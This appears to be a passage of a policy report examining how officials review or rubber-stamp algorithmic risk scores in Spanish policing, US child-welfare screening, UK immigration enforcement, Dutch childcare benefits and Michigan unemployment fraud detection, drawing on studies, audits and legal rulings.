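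Other judges have relied on the score. In 2018 a psychologist in Castellón asked a court to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters. He had threatened that they would "all end up dead". The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low, although that rating estimated the risk to the mother rather than to her daughters. Seven months later the father killed both girls. According to AlgorithmWatch, critics had faulted VioGén for overlooking the danger to children, and it began to flag that danger only in its 2019 version.

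Stefany González Escarraman reported her husband to the police near Seville in 2016 after he punched and choked her. A judge denied her a restraining order, citing the VioGén score and the husband's lack of a criminal record, and about a month later he killed her. The Times reports that VioGén had rated her risk as negligible. Her family won a judgment against the state in 2020, and hers appears to be the case in which officers had lowered the program's rating from low to negligible. If so, the judge relied on a score that the officers, rather than the algorithm, had set.

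The Basque police have used a different tool, the EPV, since 2009. It has 20 items and estimates the risk of severe violence, including killing, rather than the risk of any new attack. Its developers built it from the cases of 1,081 men reported to the police, 269 of whom had committed severe violence. The tool classified more than half of the high-risk cases as low risk. The judge receives the result with the police report. Some judges have only an hour to decide on protection and no training in how the tool works.

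Judges can nevertheless correct the score. When a woman reported her former husband in 2018, the EPV rated the risk as low. He had made no death threats, and the tool did not count his stalking of her and her daughter, which included walking around their building and ringing the entryphone. The judge read about the stalking in the file and treated the case as high risk. The score alone would not have given the judge grounds to disagree with it.

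### The 2025 overhaul

The Spanish government announced VioGén 2 in January 2025, and its protocol took effect on 30 June. Officials described VioGén 2 as a long-planned update. Two months before the announcement, according to The Star, VioGén had classified about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases as involving little risk.

The new version has no "negligible" risk level. The Ministerio del Interior says the label was inaccurate because some women rated that way later suffered attacks, a few of them serious. The lowest level is now "low", roughly the risk of an average woman among those who report violence. Officers must reassess women at this level within 60 days if a court has ordered protection and within 90 days if it has not. Some complex cases also go through a period of supervision before the police close them.

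Officers must also enter more information, which officials expect to make the predictions more accurate. This addresses the problem in cases like Hemid's only if officers have time to gather the information. The program still does not learn from new cases, and officers still see its risk level before deciding whether to raise it. Agudo had recommended that people record their own decision before they see the machine's.

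## Child-welfare screeners who overrule the score

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrule their algorithm far more often than Spanish police or Polish job-centre counsellors do. The program flags the most worrying reports for investigation by default. The county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) records that staff accepted 61% of these flags between December 2016 and November 2018 and overrode the other 39%.

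### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The county has used the tool since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, such as bodily injury. For most other reports, such as neglect or a parent's drug use, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor reviews the recommendation.

The first version of the tool used county records on welfare, criminal justice and mental health to estimate the probability that somebody would report a child again within two years and the probability that the child would enter foster care within two years. It converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the family. The county later dropped the re-report prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The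 foster care prediction is also an imperfect measure of harm, since removing a child is itself an official decision.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, observed screeners at work and report that they assessed the family and made a recommendation before running the tool and passing the file to a supervisor. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes screeners as seeing the score when they make their decision.

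A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", but staff could still close the case if a supervisor approved. By April 2024, the county had changed the display. If a family had a child under 16 and a score of 18 to 20, the software showed a "high-risk" notice instead of the number and preselected an investigation. If every child was at least seven and the score was 12 or less, it showed a "low-risk" notice and preselected no investigation. The investigators who visit families never see the score.

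### A fault that displayed wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had returned zeros in place of a family's real history, so the tool had displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and her co-authors obtained the scores it should have displayed and compared them with what staff did. They examined 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding cases where staff had no choice.

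Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its launch, but among cases that a correctly calculated score would have flagged, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners also noticed danger that the tool had missed. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group they visited, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators had not seen the scores, so their decisions are good evidence that the screeners were right to worry. The screeners avoided many of what research on automation bias calls errors of omission.

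Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the flags caused only by the fault, compared with 34% of all flags, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They still investigated the other 57% of wrongly flagged cases, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected for inflated scores outside the highest range. In a fuller statistical analysis, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) confirmed that staff usually overrode wrong scores appropriately, but found slight automation bias where closing a case required approval.

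Screeners had two sources of information that the faulty calculation lacked: the caller's account of what was happening to the child, and access to the original records, which still showed the family's true history. They may never have realised that a score was wrong. Someone who decides from the file will often agree with the correct score without detecting any error, and this protects the people affected just as well as detecting it would.

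The tool displayed no explanation of its score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing staff the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have convinced them they didn't need to check the original data.

The study covers only miscalculated scores. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a particular child, and the study could not measure how often staff noticed that.

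### Recorded discussions in Douglas County

Decision records contain staff's choices but not their reasons. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. A similar tool there scores each child's risk of removal from home within two years on a scale of 1 to 20. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Teams with access reviewed the family's history and the new report and reached an initial view before looking at the score.

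Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were later removed, which could have helped them interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score.

Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of a caseworker questioning a score that agreed with the team's view. When a score disagreed, caseworkers looked for reasons the tool might be mistaken. They argued that it lacked context and gave too much weight to old events or to particular risk factors such as alcohol. One team closed a neglect case with a score of 19 after noting, among other things, that the child had food and soap and had eventually come home from school.

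Many of these objections were reasonable. The tool did not use the new allegation, so its score could not reflect a recent divorce or a fresh injury. Other objections were guesses about how the tool worked. Caseworkers expected the score to rise with a parent's criminal record, which the tool did not use, and some admitted that they had not read the training material. Their behaviour resembles selective adherence in that they followed the score when it matched what they already believed. But that belief was a judgment about the case, and there is no evidence that it was a stereotype.

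Only two decisions changed because of a high score, and in both the team acted on a case it would otherwise have closed. In one, a score of 16 led the team to reconsider cuts that might have been scratches. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, so the team asked the colleagues handling that case to combine the two. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest one.

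Caseworkers seldom found the score a good enough reason to change their minds, but they were not resisting the tool on principle. They followed the procedure, made a game of guessing the score and did not see the tool as a threat to their authority. The recordings date from soon after the tool was introduced, and caseworkers knew that researchers would study them, so behaviour may differ elsewhere or later.

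### Racial gaps

In Allegheny County, Black families are far more likely than white families to be reported, and staff were already investigating a larger share of reports about Black children before the tool arrived. Cheng and colleagues studied whether staff widened or narrowed that gap when they overrode the score. After the county supplied better data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gave corrected figures. The table shows the share of children investigated, or the share that would have been investigated if the score alone had decided.

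| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, investigating at 15 or above | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, investigating only mandatory flags | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The gap was much smaller when staff used the tool than it would have been under the score alone. Stapleton and colleagues used a cut-off of 15 for that comparison, which would have sent investigators to 58% of all children, more than staff chose to investigate. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the cut-off. But the last row, which uses the study's counts for mandatory flags, also shows a larger gap than the staff's, even though a rule of investigating those flags would have reached far fewer children.

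Part of the explanation is that workers discounted old records. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) quotes one worker who thought that a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. After the correction, the score was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which was more accurate, and note that staff were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

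It is less certain whether the tool itself changed the gap. The first two rows of the table are nearly identical, and Fogliato and colleagues also found no significant change. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) estimates, using reports from 2010 to 2019, that the tool cut a 10.9-point gap by 3.3 points. Two of these three researchers helped build the tool. The overall reduction faded over the following years but lasted among the highest-scoring reports, where investigation is usually the default.

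Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the score-only comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to work without staff. Their result suggests that flags narrowed the racial gap when staff followed them, but overrides could also have narrowed it. Screeners had differed widely in how much more often they investigated Black families, and they differed less after the launch. The default could have restrained the most extreme screeners while others overrode it to correct for the score's reliance on old records.

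### What made disagreement possible

These workers had more opportunity to disagree than most officials who use a score. The Douglas County teams discussed each case and spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, compared with about five minutes for a Polish counsellor's whole interview. In both counties, staff had information the tool lacked and began assessing the case before they saw a score. Allegheny's approval rule may deter some overrides, but it also means that a screener who closes a flagged case shares the responsibility.

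*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a paper on child-abuse hotline screening, reports that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without it. This is a problem for an agency with high staff turnover, because new recruits may never learn to judge a case unaided. The first Allegheny screeners had learned to read a family's records before any score existed. The data on the fault in the Allegheny tool end in December 2017, when the tool was less than a year and a half old, so they may not describe the county's present staff.

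Allegheny's screeners also faced the pressures that produce rubber-stamping. The county's 2024 review of the research acknowledges that some told interviewers they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Staff knew so little about how the tool calculated scores that some reran it with slightly altered data to find out.

### Whether a mostly ignored score is worth having

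A larger trial in another Colorado county gives a more favourable picture than the Douglas County evidence, which alone makes the tool look hardly worth using because it takes up staff time and changes very few decisions. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly determined whether teams could see a similar score for each household. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, and teams recorded the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

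When teams could see a household's score, its children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Seeing the score did not lead teams to investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores, but they chose different families at every level of risk. Their notes suggest that because the score summarised the family's past, they had more time to consider what had recently changed. Anyone who measured only how often teams agreed with the score would have concluded that it made little difference.

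The trial should be replicated before other agencies rely on its result. The researchers' combined measure of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and they had not specified that combination in advance. Two of the people who built the Allegheny tool also led the research programme that included the trial.

The timing of the score may help explain why the two Colorado counties differ. In Grimon and Mills' trial, the team heard the allegation, saw the score and then deliberated, so the score could still influence the discussion. In Douglas County, the team had already reached a view before seeing the score, and when the score surprised them, they mainly defended that view. Showing the score late protects independent judgment, but it can also leave the score with little effect on the decision.

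## The UK Home Office's immigration recommendation tools

Home Office caseworkers review software recommendations on a screen where accepting one takes less work than rejecting it. The fullest account is Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a complaint the London campaign group filed with the data protection regulator in August 2025. It draws on training guides and other internal papers, many heavily redacted, that lawyers and campaigners obtained through freedom of information requests. The complaint describes these papers in detail, but Privacy International interprets them as an advocate that wants the regulator to stop the Home Office using two tools.

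### How IPIC selects cases

The Home Office piloted the larger tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), in 2016 and has added new uses since 2019. IPIC applies fixed "business rules" rather than learning from data. The rules include or exclude people on set conditions, and IPIC recommends an enforcement action for those who remain. One set of rules covers detaining people when they report to an immigration centre. Others help staff prepare removals, trace people who have lost contact, or pass names to bodies such as the health service, which may then bill the person for treatment. Its records include nationality, address, offences, associates and markers for mental illness or suicide risk.

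The rules first run on the widest possible pool of records. A manager can then narrow the results and assign them to a group of caseworkers. A caseworker who opens a recommendation sees the person's details, family status, vulnerability and any barrier to removal, such as a pending asylum claim. Some guides also tell the caseworker to check the ministry's main case databases. The caseworker then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or, under most of the rules, puts it on hold.

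Caseworkers review one person at a time, so they cannot easily judge the selection as a whole. Under some of the rules, staff can filter recommendations by age or nationality, and a Home Office equality assessment mentions using the filters to find people for charter flights. A caseworker could correctly conclude that everyone in the queue is removable without asking why they all have the same nationality.

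### Why accepting takes less work

The table shows the main differences Privacy International found in how the guides treat the two answers. Some apply to only part of the system.

| | Accepting | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Reason required | None | One from a menu, sometimes with a written explanation |
| Time to change the answer (removal, tracing and some other rules) | 5 days | 20 days |
| Guidance on changing it (digital reporting rules) | Only to correct a mistake | None |
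| Instruction to managers (data-sharing rules) | None reported | Alert the team behind the rules if "too many cases have been rejected" |

The Home Office asks staff for reasons only when they reject a recommendation. This is the clearest push towards agreement, as it was in the Polish job centres. Rejecting adds less work here, because under the removal rules a caseworker can pick "reason not listed" and leave the text box empty.

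The Home Office collects caseworkers' reasons for rejecting recommendations so that it can find faults in its rules and data. This is sensible, but it reveals only the faults that caseworkers notice. When a caseworker accepts a bad recommendation, there is no explanation for a manager to check later.

Privacy International also argues that the time limits nudge caseworkers towards accepting recommendations. This is less convincing, because a caseworker who has 20 days to reverse a rejection may feel safer making one. The limits matter more for their effect on the person concerned, because staff have four times as long to correct a rejection that wrongly spares someone from enforcement as to correct an acceptance that wrongly exposes someone to it.

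The instruction about "too many" rejections also has an innocent explanation, since a run of rejections is good evidence of a faulty rule. But the complaint reports no similar instruction about runs of acceptances, which can be evidence of careless review. Managers who oversee data sharing do have to check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases, though several of the other guides mention no such check.

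There is little evidence on how often caseworkers accept the tools' recommendations. In its evaluation of the pilot, the Home Office noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working, but Privacy International quotes no figure, and better recommendations could explain the rise. The Home Office also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for rejecting a recommendation, so it could learn little from many rejections about what had gone wrong. The complaint includes no current acceptance rate or data on how long a review takes.

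### How the EMRT reviews ankle tags

The second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), concerns foreign nationals with criminal convictions who are on immigration bail and face deportation. The law requires the Home Office to track them electronically unless doing so would be impractical or breach their human rights. Staff must review each person's tracking every three months, and in November 2022 they began using the EMRT for these reviews.

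The caseworker enters the person's identification number, and the form fills in details such as the sentence and a harm score based on the offence. The score runs up to 600 and falls into one of five tiers, which determine the minimum time on each tracking device. A score of at least 400 puts someone in the second-highest tier, which typically corresponds to a six-year sentence. That tier means 12 months on an ankle tag followed by 30 months on a handheld tracker. Privacy International found no document that explains exactly how the tool calculates the score.

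The caseworker then records any illness or other vulnerability. If there is evidence that it justifies a change of device, and a senior enough official has requested the change, the form goes straight to a recommendation. Otherwise the caseworker enters flat batteries, attempts to tamper with the tag, new convictions and missed appointments. The tool compares some of these with unpublished limits that vary by tier. A person whose tag has been out of contact for more than seven days without a good excuse counts as non-compliant in every tier. Finally, the caseworker enters whether removal is imminent and whether there are other serious risks.

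A red result means the person should stay on the ankle tag. A green result means they should move to the handheld device, which also tracks location around the clock and requires several fingerprint scans a day. The tool cannot recommend ending the tracking. Under the training materials, caseworkers are supposed to consider that option themselves, but the materials include no guidance or form for doing so.

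For a green result, the form supplies the official's reasoning as standard text, including the words "I have decided it is proportionate for X to be transitioned". This wording is not evidence that anyone weighed proportionality, because the caseworker would send it whether or not they had reviewed the case carefully.

Checks by senior staff also favour keeping the tag. An authorising officer must approve a move to the handheld device and can send the case back. For a decision to keep the ankle tag, the only follow-up mentioned in the materials is a report on the outcome and any feedback. A caseworker therefore needs a colleague's approval to override a red result, but apparently not to override a green one.

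Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office says it used the EMRT in all cases, staff carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews. They ended tracking in about 16 of them (0.9%). Privacy International presents this as evidence of deficient review. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the law makes tracking the default for this group and a careful reviewer would also keep most people on it. The figure also does not measure how often staff overrode the tool. It leaves out every case in which they changed red to green or green to red, and it counts only decisions to end tracking, which the tool cannot recommend.

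It is disputed whether the EMRT is still in use. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 for lack of evidence that it made reviews more efficient. Privacy International points to a May 2024 letter in which a tagged man's lawyers were told that staff had entered his details into a "support tool". The date of his review is redacted, so it may have happened before August 2023. But the Home Office still stated in its January 2025 bail policy that decision-makers may have access to such a tool.

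### The complaint and the Home Office's reply

Privacy International argues that both tools breached Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. In its view, caseworkers lacked the guidance, training and information to review the recommendations properly, and the people affected could not comment on them. It relies on a 2023 judgment in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's human checks on drivers suspected of fraud were only a "symbolic act". The court gave similar reasons: the checks did not cover all the relevant information, drivers could not give their side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers were qualified.

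The argument is strongest for the EMRT's harm score. A caseworker can reject the tool's recommendation but, according to the complaint, cannot shorten the minimum period on the ankle tag because they think the score is too high. For anyone still within that period, the score determines the result. Privacy International compares this with the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling, which treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right because a low one led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". British courts may take that ruling into account but are not bound by it.

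For IPIC, the argument depends more on what caseworkers do in practice. They have formal authority to reject any recommendation. Lawyers at Duncan Lewis Solicitors searched their clients' files and found that caseworkers had rejected recommendations in clear-cut cases, such as when a person still needed a travel document. Privacy International infers that staff do not weigh harder questions, such as whether to detain someone who is ill but removable, but one firm's clients are too small a sample to establish that.

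The Home Office had set out its position on IPIC before the complaint, during a dispute over the release of documents. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the ministry said that a member of staff considers each recommendation and that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects". It also said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that accepting one does not trigger the action, because staff must still enter it in another system. One of the training guides supports this last point, since staff who accept a recommendation to move someone to digital reporting must then set it up themselves. This second step gives them another chance to notice an error, though the guides contain no instruction to re-examine the case.

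The ministry also maintained that IPIC only suggests which case to work on next. If so, the tool allocates work and a person decides the case later. That description fits less well when the tool recommends detaining someone at their next appointment, because the recommendation already specifies the outcome and the official only has to agree.

In the same notice, the Information Commissioner accepted that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool" and involves no profiling. The Home Office cites this finding with some reason, but the Commissioner was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold documents under freedom of information law and did not examine the quality of the human review. Privacy International points out that the Home Office's own data protection assessment acknowledges that IPIC involves profiling.

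Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the regulator is investigating the data protection complaint. No outcome appears to be public yet. An earlier complaint by the group led to a formal warning to the Home Office over its GPS tagging of asylum seekers.

Inaccurate records can mislead even a careful official. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes a separate case involving Helios, a border watch-list system introduced in October 2024. Errors in its records led border staff to wrongly detain people for extra checks. Staff had no proper way to report errors, and the Home Office told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record at fault. The Home Office took more than a year to introduce even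 a temporary reporting system. Helios is not part of IPIC, but IPIC's reviewers face a similar risk. They check recommendations against Home Office databases, so if a mistake in those databases led to the recommendation, the check will confirm it.

Secrecy around these tools makes independent scrutiny difficult. *Automated Discrimination*, Chiusi's (2026) report for the Open Rights Group, describes IPIC as opaque and finds that officials routinely cite national security to refuse or redact disclosures. The report covers the whole immigration system, including AI summaries of asylum interviews, and calls for stronger freedom of information laws and a robust public register of government AI tools. Without acceptance rates and review times, outsiders cannot check either the Home Office's or Privacy International's account of how caseworkers use the tools.

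### The test of "meaningful human involvement"

While the complaint was pending, the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, so the old rules still govern decisions made before the complaint.

The amended *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts the regulator's existing interpretation of "solely" into statute. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the matching law enforcement provisions in the Data Protection Act, uses the same definition.

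The Act also relaxed the rules that depend on this definition. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator as saying that the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The table shows how the main rules apply when software recommends a decision with serious effects and an official signs it.

| Official's involvement | Sensitive data, such as health records | Legal position |
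|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | Used or not used | The special rules do not apply, but general data protection law does |
| Not meaningful | Not used | Allowed if the person is told and can comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention |
| Not meaningful | Used | Banned without explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest; the same safeguards apply |

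Rubber-stamping alone no longer breaks the rules on automated decisions for many public bodies, as long as they provide the safeguards. The Home Office faces stricter rules because both of its tools use health information. If its caseworkers' review is not meaningful, it needs both a legal basis for automating the decision and a substantial public interest. Privacy International argued under the old law that no such legal basis exists.

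Much therefore depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted, because the legislation does not define it. The only factor the legislation requires to be considered is the extent to which profiling produced the decision. It does not mention time, workload or screen design. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that the regulator expects employers to ensure a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has authority to change it. IPIC's caseworkers would formally meet that test, however quickly they decide. The EMRT's minimum periods would probably fail it, if caseworkers really cannot change them.

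LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, recommends that review be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. That standard covers the conditions in which officials work, but it does not bind the Home Office.

A recommendation may also fall outside the rules because it is not a "decision". According to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, the regulator's draft guidance of March 2026 proposes a broad definition of the word, which makes it harder to argue that a tool merely sorts cases. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published with the draft, acknowledges evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring whether a particular kind of review counts as meaningful, including the kind their own departments use.

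The new safeguards are also hard to claim for someone who does not know that software was involved. An agency must tell people when a decision was solely automated, but the agency itself judges whether its officials were meaningfully involved. The Home Office considers that its officials are, and Privacy International found no notice telling migrants that IPIC may process their data. A person detained after an IPIC recommendation may therefore never learn that there was a recommendation to challenge.

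## Fraud flags in Dutch childcare benefits and Michigan unemployment insurance

Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit applications could not see the risk score that had sent an application to them or the reasons for it, whereas Home Office caseworkers can see what their software recommends. Michigan used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, in most cases before any official had looked at the file. Both governments later reviewed thousands of these cases, and the reviews provide unusually detailed evidence of what the human checks achieved.

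### How the Dutch model chose applications

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents who received too much must repay the difference. In April 2013 Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, began using a "risk classification model" to find mistaken applications for childcare and rent benefits before it paid them.

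The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, describes how the model worked. Staff trained it on thousands of earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Each month, the model compared new applications and changes with those examples and gave each a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Toeslagen sent the highest-scoring applications to officials and automatically approved low-scoring ones.

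The model used information such as income, benefit debts, number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. A small parental contribution often raised the score considerably, which counted against poorer parents because the state covers most of their costs. Until October 2018 the childcare model also used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) ruled in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented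 among those selected.

Toeslagen based the number of applications it reviewed on how many staff were available, so its officials probably had more time per case than Polish job-centre counsellors. New applicants received nothing until the official had finished the review, which sometimes took months, and existing recipients had to wait for any increase they had requested.

### Reviewing a flag without its reasons

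Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the official received no information about why an application had scored highly. Amnesty relied on the data protection authority's report, which quotes the tax authority admitting this. A month after Amnesty published, the Dutch finance ministry confirmed it to parliament and added that officials did not know the score either.

Hiding a score can improve a review because officials cannot simply defer to it. Allegheny County's investigators never see the family's score. Dutch officials could not defer to a score either, and they left many applications unchanged. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study of these reviews, they reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the cases the model selected. About 26,000 of the selected cases concerned childcare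 benefit.

Officials weren't told why the model had flagged an application, so they had no particular suspicion to confirm or dismiss. An official who knows that the model flagged a long distance between home and nursery can close the case once the parent explains that the nursery is near work. Toeslagen's officials instead checked the application against the legal requirements in general and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. This kind of check can turn up a missing document unrelated to the flag.

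Reviewers also could not see when nationality had raised someone's score. Amnesty does not accuse individual officials of choosing whom to investigate by nationality, because the model had already made that selection. Even an official who treated every parent in the queue alike would not have corrected the bias in who was placed there. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

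Officials' decisions then became new training examples for the model. If an official wrongly cut a benefit because Toeslagen had mislaid a document, the model could learn to treat similar applications as risky. The 60 to 70% figure therefore does not show that the model was right that often.

Parents were no better informed. Amnesty International found that when they asked which information was wrong or missing, the tax authority often did not answer. Amnesty also points out a perverse effect of the GDPR, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. Parents whose applications the system approved automatically had that right, but the parents who needed an explanation did not, because their applications had gone to an official.

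The ministry seems to have accepted that withholding the reasons was a mistake. In 2021 it tested a replacement on 500 rent benefit applications. Officials knew why each application had been selected and told the applicant.

### The recovery rules

Much of the harm came from what officials did after an application was selected. Until the end of 2019 Toeslagen applied the law so strictly that small mistakes could cost parents the entire benefit. Amnesty International cites a missing signature on a childcare contract and a parental contribution paid late or not in full. Toeslagen could then reclaim everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros. Poorer parents owed the most because they had received the most. If Toeslagen had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and refused to let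 them repay in instalments.

The 2024 study tested whether officials treated people the model selected more harshly than others. Toeslagen staff who had not handled the model's cases examined the files, and two outside professors checked the method. For childcare, the staff compared 600 files the model had selected with 600 selected because the benefit was large.

| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
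|---|---|---|
| Official asked for information | 448 | 499 |
| Parent did not reply fully | 221 | 197 |
| Official then sent a reminder | 71 (32%) | 14 (7%) |
| Parent objected or asked for a review | 67 | 81 |
| Objection or request succeeded | 46 (69%) | 51 (63%) |
| Official marked the parent for manual checks in future | 233 (39%) | 186 (31%) |

The study found no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly overall, although they marked more of those parents for future checks. This is weak reassurance, because the comparison group was treated badly too. The law required officials to send a reminder before stopping a benefit. In a sample of 100 cases where the model selected a childcare benefit claim and officials then stopped the benefit, 88 parents had not replied fully, and officials sent reminders to six of them. Officials could have sent the other reminders without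 knowing anything about the algorithm. The researchers did not assess whether any decision was correct, and they sampled equal numbers of each outcome, so the percentages do not describe all cases.

The model mainly determined who would face these rules. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected for either benefit, about 5,500 are also recognised victims of the scandal, which affected tens of thousands of parents and children. Many victims were therefore harmed through other routes. In one fraud investigation, officials received an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals and investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. There was some overlap between the routes, since the Ministerie van Financiën later discovered that Toeslagen had also passed the model's scores to staff who investigated suspected organised fraud.

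### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013 and used it to decide fraud cases until August 2015. The system looked for conflicts between claimants' reports and other records, such as wages reported by employers. In a reply to auditors about later claims, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said the system opened an "issue" that could lead to a demand for repayment and a fraud penalty, and sent the person a questionnaire. If the person didn't answer, the system could decide from the records it already had, so a mismatch could become a finding of fraud.

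Some mismatches came from the agency's arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, and the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight weeks. The employer would report $6,500, which the agency would average to $500 a week over 13 weeks. The person would then appear to have hidden $500 of earnings in each of the eight weeks.

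The system also reopened old claims. Government Technology reported that the system decided cases from as far back as 2007, so some people had to account for individual weeks of work many years earlier. The consultants CSG found that these older cases made up a third of the agency's workload in September 2014, and expected the backlog to continue.

### What the error rates say about adding a person

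The best-known figure for MiDAS, an error rate of 93%, comes from the state's first, partial review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that the state had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The agency's director, Dale (2023), was still citing 93%.

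The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's full review gave a lower rate. It covered all 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| How the agency found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, partial review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
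| Software alone, full review (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

When the agency reversed a case, it withdrew the accusation of fraud, but that did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money. According to the agency, most people whose cases it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to deceive. Conflicting records and unanswered questionnaires are poor evidence of intent.

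The fall from 85% to 44% does not prove that adding a person helped, because the agency did not refer cases to investigators at random. The review also covered only cases that had ended in a penalty, so it left out every flag that an investigator had dismissed.

The 44% error rate in investigators' fraud findings could have come from effective review or from rubber-stamping, depending on how many of the flags sent to them were wrong. Suppose that 85 of every 100 flags were wrong, the same share as among the software's own findings, and that investigators upheld all 15 correct ones. A 44% error rate would then mean that they upheld about 12 of the wrong flags and dismissed the other 73, which would be an effective check. But if only 44 of every 100 flags were wrong, investigators who approved every flag without reading the file would have had the same error rate.

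For the people accused, either explanation is bad. Nearly 10,000 fraud findings that had involved an investigator did not survive the agency's own review.

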